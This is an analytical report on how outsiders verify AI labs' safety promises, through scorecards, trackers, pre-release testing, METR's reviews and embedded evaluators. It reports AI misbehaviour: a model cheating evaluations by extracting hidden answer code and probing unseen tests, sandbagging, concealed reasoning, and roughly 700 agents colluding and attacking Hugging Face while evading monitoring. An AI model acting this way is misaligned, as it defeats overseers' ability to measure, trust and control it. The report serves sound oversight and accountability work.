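Better drafting may not be enough to make a commitment checkable. Writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" labs goes beyond what anyone could verify. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes in a personal capacity.

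According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies' claims about this risk are therefore too general to confirm or refute cleanly, and no company addresses all the important questions. Shared safety standards would require a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well that works. Cotra therefore thinks the most urgent task is to produce much more evidence. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

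Cotra expects several benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that leave out the practical details. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could challenge the conclusions. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a lab to hire friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some secrecy will remain. For example, METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code.

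Her argument is convincing for claims such as "the risk from misalignment is low". An auditor who certified that claim today would mostly add a second opinion to the company's. Her argument also fits the 20% pledge, even though that was a promise about resources. An auditor who visited OpenAI in 2024 would have had to decide what the pledge meant before checking it. Publishing the underlying figures would have been more useful than a verdict.

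It applies much less to promises that are already precise. Counting the employees who received a Risk Report, or comparing the time of an OpenAI alert with the company's 30-minute target, doesn't require a better science of alignment. Such checks can also uncover real danger. A routine inspection might have shown months earlier whether Anthropic's biological filters were running on every platform. Cotra herself considers compliance audits valuable, so the two kinds of work can go on together.

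Her case for publishing evidence applies to these audits too. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

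## What can outsiders check from public evidence?

Most outsiders will never see such a review, but they can learn a good deal from a lab's documents, public statements and released models without asking permission. These sources are most useful when the lab has promised to publish something, because the absence of the document is then evidence that the lab did not keep its promise.

### Methods that need no cooperation

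Outsiders can check whether companies have published what they promised, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the easiest form of monitoring. They can also compare a model's release date with the date of its system card. In early 2025, OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research model weeks after the model's launch, according to Fortune (2025).

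Web pages change, so it's worth saving a copy of a promise on the day the lab makes it. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, often has dated copies. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, used it to recover a model card for Gemini 3 that had gone offline. Google launched the model soon afterwards, so it may have posted the card too early. Archived copies can show that a page changed between two dates, but not why.

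The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, tracks changes to labs' safety policies on a site called Watchtower. Under the Seoul text archived by AGORA, signatories must publicly explain changes in how they meet their commitments, so weakening a framework without explanation would itself be a breach.

A journalist or watchdog can also ask the company a question and publish the answer, which people can then compare with later documents. A question about a particular clause and date is more useful than a general one, which a press office can answer by saying that the company takes safety seriously.

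Outsiders can test released models. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports very large differences. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task 0.8% of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best in a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model read. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly on both tests.

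Such figures help someone choose a model, but they rarely show that a lab broke a promise, because few labs promise a particular score. xAI was an exception. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they act more independently. The score gave outsiders grounds to question the release, but it couldn't show whether xAI had always meant to exempt coding models.

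### The White House study

Scorecards apply these methods to many companies at once. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers or had a bounty scheme. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

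The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero meant only that the researchers had not found enough evidence. Readers can infer little from a zero about how well a company secured its model weights, because the companies had never promised to publish evidence of this and had security reasons not to. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

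Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. In the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. A missing document is much stronger evidence of failure for this commitment than it is for the other seven. It still isn't conclusive, because the commitments covered only new models more powerful than earlier ones, and some signatories may not have released any.

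Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part. This would take little effort and spare researchers from searching through hundreds of documents, some of which companies had buried deep in their websites or withdrawn.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. FLI collected public evidence and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get each company's score between 0 and 4.3.

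| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
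| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did better on information sharing than on risk assessment, except Meta, which got the same grade for both. This fits the idea that publishing is easier than careful testing, though the experts may also have marked some domains more harshly than others.

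Small differences in these scores mean very little. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal or beat Z.ai's in all six domains, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 points higher. Rounding probably explains this, but readers can't check because FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

The Index also goes out of date quickly. For the edition that puts OpenAI first for risk assessment, FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological filters.

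Deciding how much each indicator should count is also difficult. FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain, so its experts can give less weight to an indicator they think trivial, but two experts may score the same company differently because they weight the indicators differently.

| | Publication | Safeguards | Total if publication counts for 60% | Total if publication counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
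| Company A | 90 | 50 | 74 | 66 |
| Company B | 50 | 80 | 62 | 68 |

With the first set of weights, Company A's total is (0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 50) = 74, and it wins easily. With the second, Company B wins by two points, although both companies' scores are unchanged. Company B leads whenever publication counts for less than about 43% of the total. A reader who cares mainly about safeguards should therefore use the safeguards column instead of the total.

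### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, so outsiders could easily track whether they did. That month, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade.

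Trackers can disagree because they count different things. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the eventual twenty signatories as having failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese companies it examined. METR counts only six as having published nothing, because it lists IBM and Samsung separately for publishing something related.

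A tracker that checks only whether a document exists can also overstate compliance. xAI published a draft in February 2025, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders, and a fuller version came six months after the deadline. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework when FLI assessed it in summer 2026. Outsiders could establish both failures without the companies' help.

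### Why disclosure can count for more than conduct

Scorecards based on public evidence can give credit only for what is public. Suppose one company runs a mediocre test for biological risks and publishes the results, while another runs a much better test and keeps it private. Only the first company gets the point, and the second scores the same zero as a company that ran no test. Publishing the results would raise the second company's score without making its models any safer.

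FLI acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues argue that using company documents is fair because companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. This treats companies alike, but it also lets them improve their scores through better publicity. The Transparency Index and grades for the text of safety frameworks avoid some of this confusion because they are presented only as measures of openness and written promises.

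Some of FLI's indicators are even further from conduct. Two of them record actions a company could take without testing any models, namely answering FLI's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe.

There is still a good case for rewarding disclosure, because nobody can check a company that publishes nothing. Lists of broken promises create a worse incentive, which is to keep promises vague. xAI was easy to accuse because it had committed to a specific number. If it had promised only that its models would be "appropriately honest", it could have released the same model with much less criticism.

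### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. The promise had no deadline. By 2 April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune that day that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one, and Fortune reported that it appeared to have violated its promises to the US government and international bodies.

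Google eventually published a model card. The public record, including Google's own reply, shows that people could use the model for at least a week before the card existed. Outsiders can't prove from this record that Google broke its promise, because the promise had no deadline and it could be argued that a late report still counts. But a late report would be a poor way to keep the promise, since people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it.

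Outsiders also could not confirm Google's statement that the tests took place before the release. A card published later can describe the tests, but only dated internal records could show when staff ran them.

### The wording behind GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, concerned one table in the company's framework. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High for cyberattacks. The column listing this requirement contains no further condition. But the column beside it, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

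OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that the company treated as High for cyberattacks, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's internal use, but this monitoring did not work in real time, and the company admitted that it would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

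In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this model did.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to put the required safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode's founder is one of seven experts who grade companies for FLI, so these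 critics are not all independent of the scorecards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The mention of autonomy in the next column gives OpenAI's interpretation some support, but it appears in an explanation of the danger, not in the list of duties. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rules can also follow the stricter reading until it changes them.

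Outsiders could establish from public documents what the framework said, when OpenAI announced its narrower reading, and that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of its own standard. They couldn't tell whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI itself had no robust test for it. The system card also reports that CAISI, a US government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. That makes the lack of a robust test more worrying, though such progress is not the same as carrying out an attack without direction.

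Outsiders also couldn't tell how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, which matters because the duty applies only to large-scale use. On the separate question of whether OpenAI broke Californian law, the state attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Which model was Gemini 3 Deep Think?

On 12 February, the same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models for difficult problems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, committed Google to running evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

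The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Both replies are reported only in Gallagher's article, which makes the accusation against Google.

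A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google's own documents partly support both accounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, which fits the first reply. However, the previous generation of Deep Think had its own *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. After Gemini 3 launched, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google was still testing the safety of Gemini 3 Deep Think before its full release. Google thus treated the mode as needing separate checks. The line between an old model and a new one is also unclear, since Google DeepMind's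 *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the later model as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

Deep Think is designed to solve harder problems than the ordinary mode, so it could score higher even on the same model, and the jump in the score doesn't show which model was used. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. But whether the clause applies, as quoted, depends on how much performance improved, whichever model was responsible. If the update was a material improvement, Google had to evaluate it even if its first reply was correct.

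Outsiders could establish the dates and the scores. If Gallagher quotes Google accurately, they could also see that Google's first answer left out evaluations it later said it had done. They could not find out which model the product had been running or what the additional evaluations covered. The quoted clause requires Google to run evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them, so the absence of a public report doesn't prove a breach. Google could settle most of these questions by publicly naming the model version it used and giving the dates of the tests.

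Google published version 3.1 of its framework two months later. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new text makes it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses new versions of its models.

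## What can invited testers and reviewers establish?

Google could have shown a trusted outsider which model Deep Think was running without revealing it to competitors. Labs already share non-public information with selected outsiders, mostly for two kinds of work. In testing before release, an evaluator runs its own tasks on a model to measure what the model can do. In a review of a risk report, an evaluator judges whether the lab's evidence supports its conclusion.

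A tester needs access to the model, preferably both the version customers will get and one without safeguards. Seeing the model's raw reasoning also helps. Even then, the tester learns little about how staff use the model inside the company or how well they supervise it. A reviewer needs the unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who will answer questions, but usually doesn't repeat the lab's experiments. If the lab has left out an important fact, the reviewer may never know to ask about it.

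### What testers get and what they agree to

METR had limited access in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It could not train GPT-4 further to look for hidden abilities, and it never tested the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. It later asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

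Access has improved since then. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model before its release. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and acting alone for long periods. Another is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field. OpenAI had biologists work through their own scenarios with a model that refuses nothing, then score how much it would help an expert compared with a novice.

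OpenAI uses methodology reviews when outsiders would struggle to run a test themselves. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment for this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can therefore see where the assessors and the company disagreed, although the assessors had to rely on OpenAI's experiments.

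By default, testers get models that OpenAI intends to release. When an evaluation calls for it, OpenAI may also provide some of its own test results, a version with fewer safeguards or the model's raw reasoning. The reasoning can reveal "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. OpenAI's policy sets no minimum time for testing. It also does not guarantee that the version tested will be the final one, so the problem METR had with GPT-4 could recur.

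Labs have good security reasons to limit evaluators' access, because attackers can target evaluators too. METR's *Updates* records two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator that relies on such fees still has a reason to want to be invited back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though it accepts free access and model use. METR can afford to refuse fees partly because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months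 to August 2026.

The rules on publication are stricter than those on payment. OpenAI must approve assessors' publications in writing, and says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its published contract excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms. A tester who found a dangerous ability before release would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the generally available version of the model. The tester might therefore be able to repeat the work after release, but customers would already have the model by then.

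METR can also test some models without an invitation. It lists fifteen evaluations up to September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and had no company involvement.

### The government institutes

The UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI also test frontier models. They don't need a lab's fees, and government staff may be able to use secret information that a nonprofit can't get, which matters most for nuclear weapons. OpenAI mentions its work with both but lists it separately from its third-party assessments. The policy doesn't explain how early they receive a model, what access they get or whether OpenAI can stop them from publishing.

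These terms affect how much the public learns. OpenAI published CAISI's observations about GPT-5.3-Codex in its system card and controlled the wording. AISI had its own transcripts of the July 2026 cyber tests, but the public benefits from such evidence only if the institute is free to publish it.

### A test that gave three answers

METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good access doesn't guarantee a clear result. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without the usual restrictions. It also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to setting up its coding software.

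METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model kept cheating, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. In others, it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

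The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The second estimate is more than twenty times the first, and the upper end of the last interval is over five years of full-time work. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

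METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, reasonably, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR based this conclusion on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected incidents of cheating and concealment by the model and had told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misalignment too. This looks less reassuring now. The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI's agents broke through multiple systems over two months before they reached Hugging Face in July, and that nobody realised what they were doing. METR published its evaluation on 26 June,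 probably while this was going on.

METR says that a traditional test before release can't establish whether a future model that misbehaves less is better aligned or merely better at avoiding detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to tell the difference. METR also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions.

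### Reviewing Anthropic's evidence

A reviewer can examine some of the internal evidence that a tester lacks. METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and 20 October 2026, with different amounts of access.

In its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own was very low but not negligible. Its three main claims about Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of questions and revisions. METR saw the full report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests and evidence about the company's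 monitors.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a model would struggle to conceal bad intentions during complex work. METR thought training might teach a model to leave such intentions out of its written reasoning, and to recognise tests, without the model deliberately planning to do either. METR considered significant misalignment of this kind unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

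METR could also check Anthropic's redactions, which ordinary readers cannot do. It compared the public report with the full one and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction. It judged the redactions justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence about differences between models, which Anthropic did. The final version of METR's review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms.

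### How far to trust a company's answers

Much of the 2025 review depended on Anthropic answering questions honestly and correctly. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that METR knew about any special tools that made the model more capable. Anthropic's answers remain confidential. METR wanted to compare them with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

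In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

METR's question exposed a problem in the evidence, which counts in favour of the review. It also shows that good faith isn't enough, because a company can be sincerely wrong about its own training, as Anthropic later was with its Mythos models. A reviewer who can search the training records is more likely to find such errors than one who must think of the right question. One interview is a very weak check on a company with thousands of decisions to account for, but it's better than accepting the written answers alone.

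### A correct conclusion with poor support

METR's second review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR had its own measurements of the model and access to five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public report. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and there might be more that nobody had found.

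METR added that it was more confident because customers had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. It is also less informative about what the model might do inside Anthropic, where it could have access to more sensitive systems.

The May review was the most critical. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research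 had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's argument also had a gap. It concentrated on full automation, but AI could speed up AI research a great deal before it replaced every researcher. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

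Anthropic then prepared changes to the section. METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took them into account but still found the support inadequate. METR had recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress. By August, Anthropic was using its CoBench test, though METR's advice may not have been the reason.

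In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but found weak grounds for Anthropic's belief that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, so the review shouldn't be treated as a pass. A lab that reaches the right answer from a poor survey may reach the wrong one next time, when the model is more dangerous. Exposing such weaknesses is the main advantage of having someone review the argument as well as the model. A tester might have reported only that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the weakness would have gone unnoticed.

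The fourth review covered the misalignment chapter of the August report, in which Anthropic rated the risk "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarised METR's response to the August report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

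A reviewer in this position can spot faulty reasoning but is unlikely to discover that a fact is missing. Even a full copy of the February report, for example, would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for METR five days before the October review appeared, but the reviewers had started under the older terms. METR had the wider access for its next review, published on 5 November.

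### Four labs at once

METR has also tried assessing several companies together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also described how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

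METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to detect or shut down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR also records that outside testers found weaknesses in internal monitoring during separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI.

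METR chose a period to review instead of waiting for a product launch, so it could examine models that the public might never use. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

But any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it removed some interesting supporting details without specifically noting their removal.

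METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The four competitors might not have taken part otherwise, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the comparisons would have been among the most useful results for a reader who wants to know which lab controls its agents best.

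### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Outside tests of the finished model could not have provided this account, because the evidence was in records of what the agents had written and done.

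The investigators' 91-page report was the fullest account of the attack when it appeared, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack, out of a period of about two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole period in less depth, so the public has mainly the company's account of the earlier weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had invited the researchers in.

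The three investigators also lacked the time to read everything that hundreds of agents had written. They used AI models to help analyse the records, and those models resembled the ones that had carried out the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the newspaper that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. With longer access, the investigators could have checked more of its conclusions by hand.

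Finding out why the agents attacked would take more than a record of what they did. In July, METR had called for outside experts to lead such investigations, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants the experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. They could then test whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether a particular part of their training had encouraged the behaviour.

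## On what terms do evaluators work inside the labs?

An investigation of that kind needs people who can stay longer than six days and search a company's records themselves. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let such people into Anthropic and published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the first step of his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to its systems, records or people. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

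The phrase leaves some room for interpretation, since no employee can open every file. But an ordinary employee can read internal messages, talk to colleagues without asking permission and stay on from one project to the next. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an embedded evaluator's primary function as checking whether the lab follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who only measured how well a model hides its reasoning would be doing useful work but would not be performing that function.

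Outsiders had already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI for short periods. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR published a summary in March. From 21 July to 11 August, a METR researcher and a Redwood Research colleague did similar work at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two saw internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed on the premises.

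OpenAI received a 61-page report from that exercise, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. Evaluators with continuing access could have checked them.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment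 risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, as METR does. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare what it learns at different labs.

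METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

How much METR can publish therefore depends on which categories of information Anthropic can remove, and accounts of these differ. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives customer data, privileged information and architecture as examples. NDTV lists the same three as things METR can't see. If the categories go no further, METR could publish nearly everything it learns. But according to Infobae, Anthropic has also described information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and much of the evidence about risk concerns those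 subjects.

The terms are better than those the labs first wanted. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, cites a source who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

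Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

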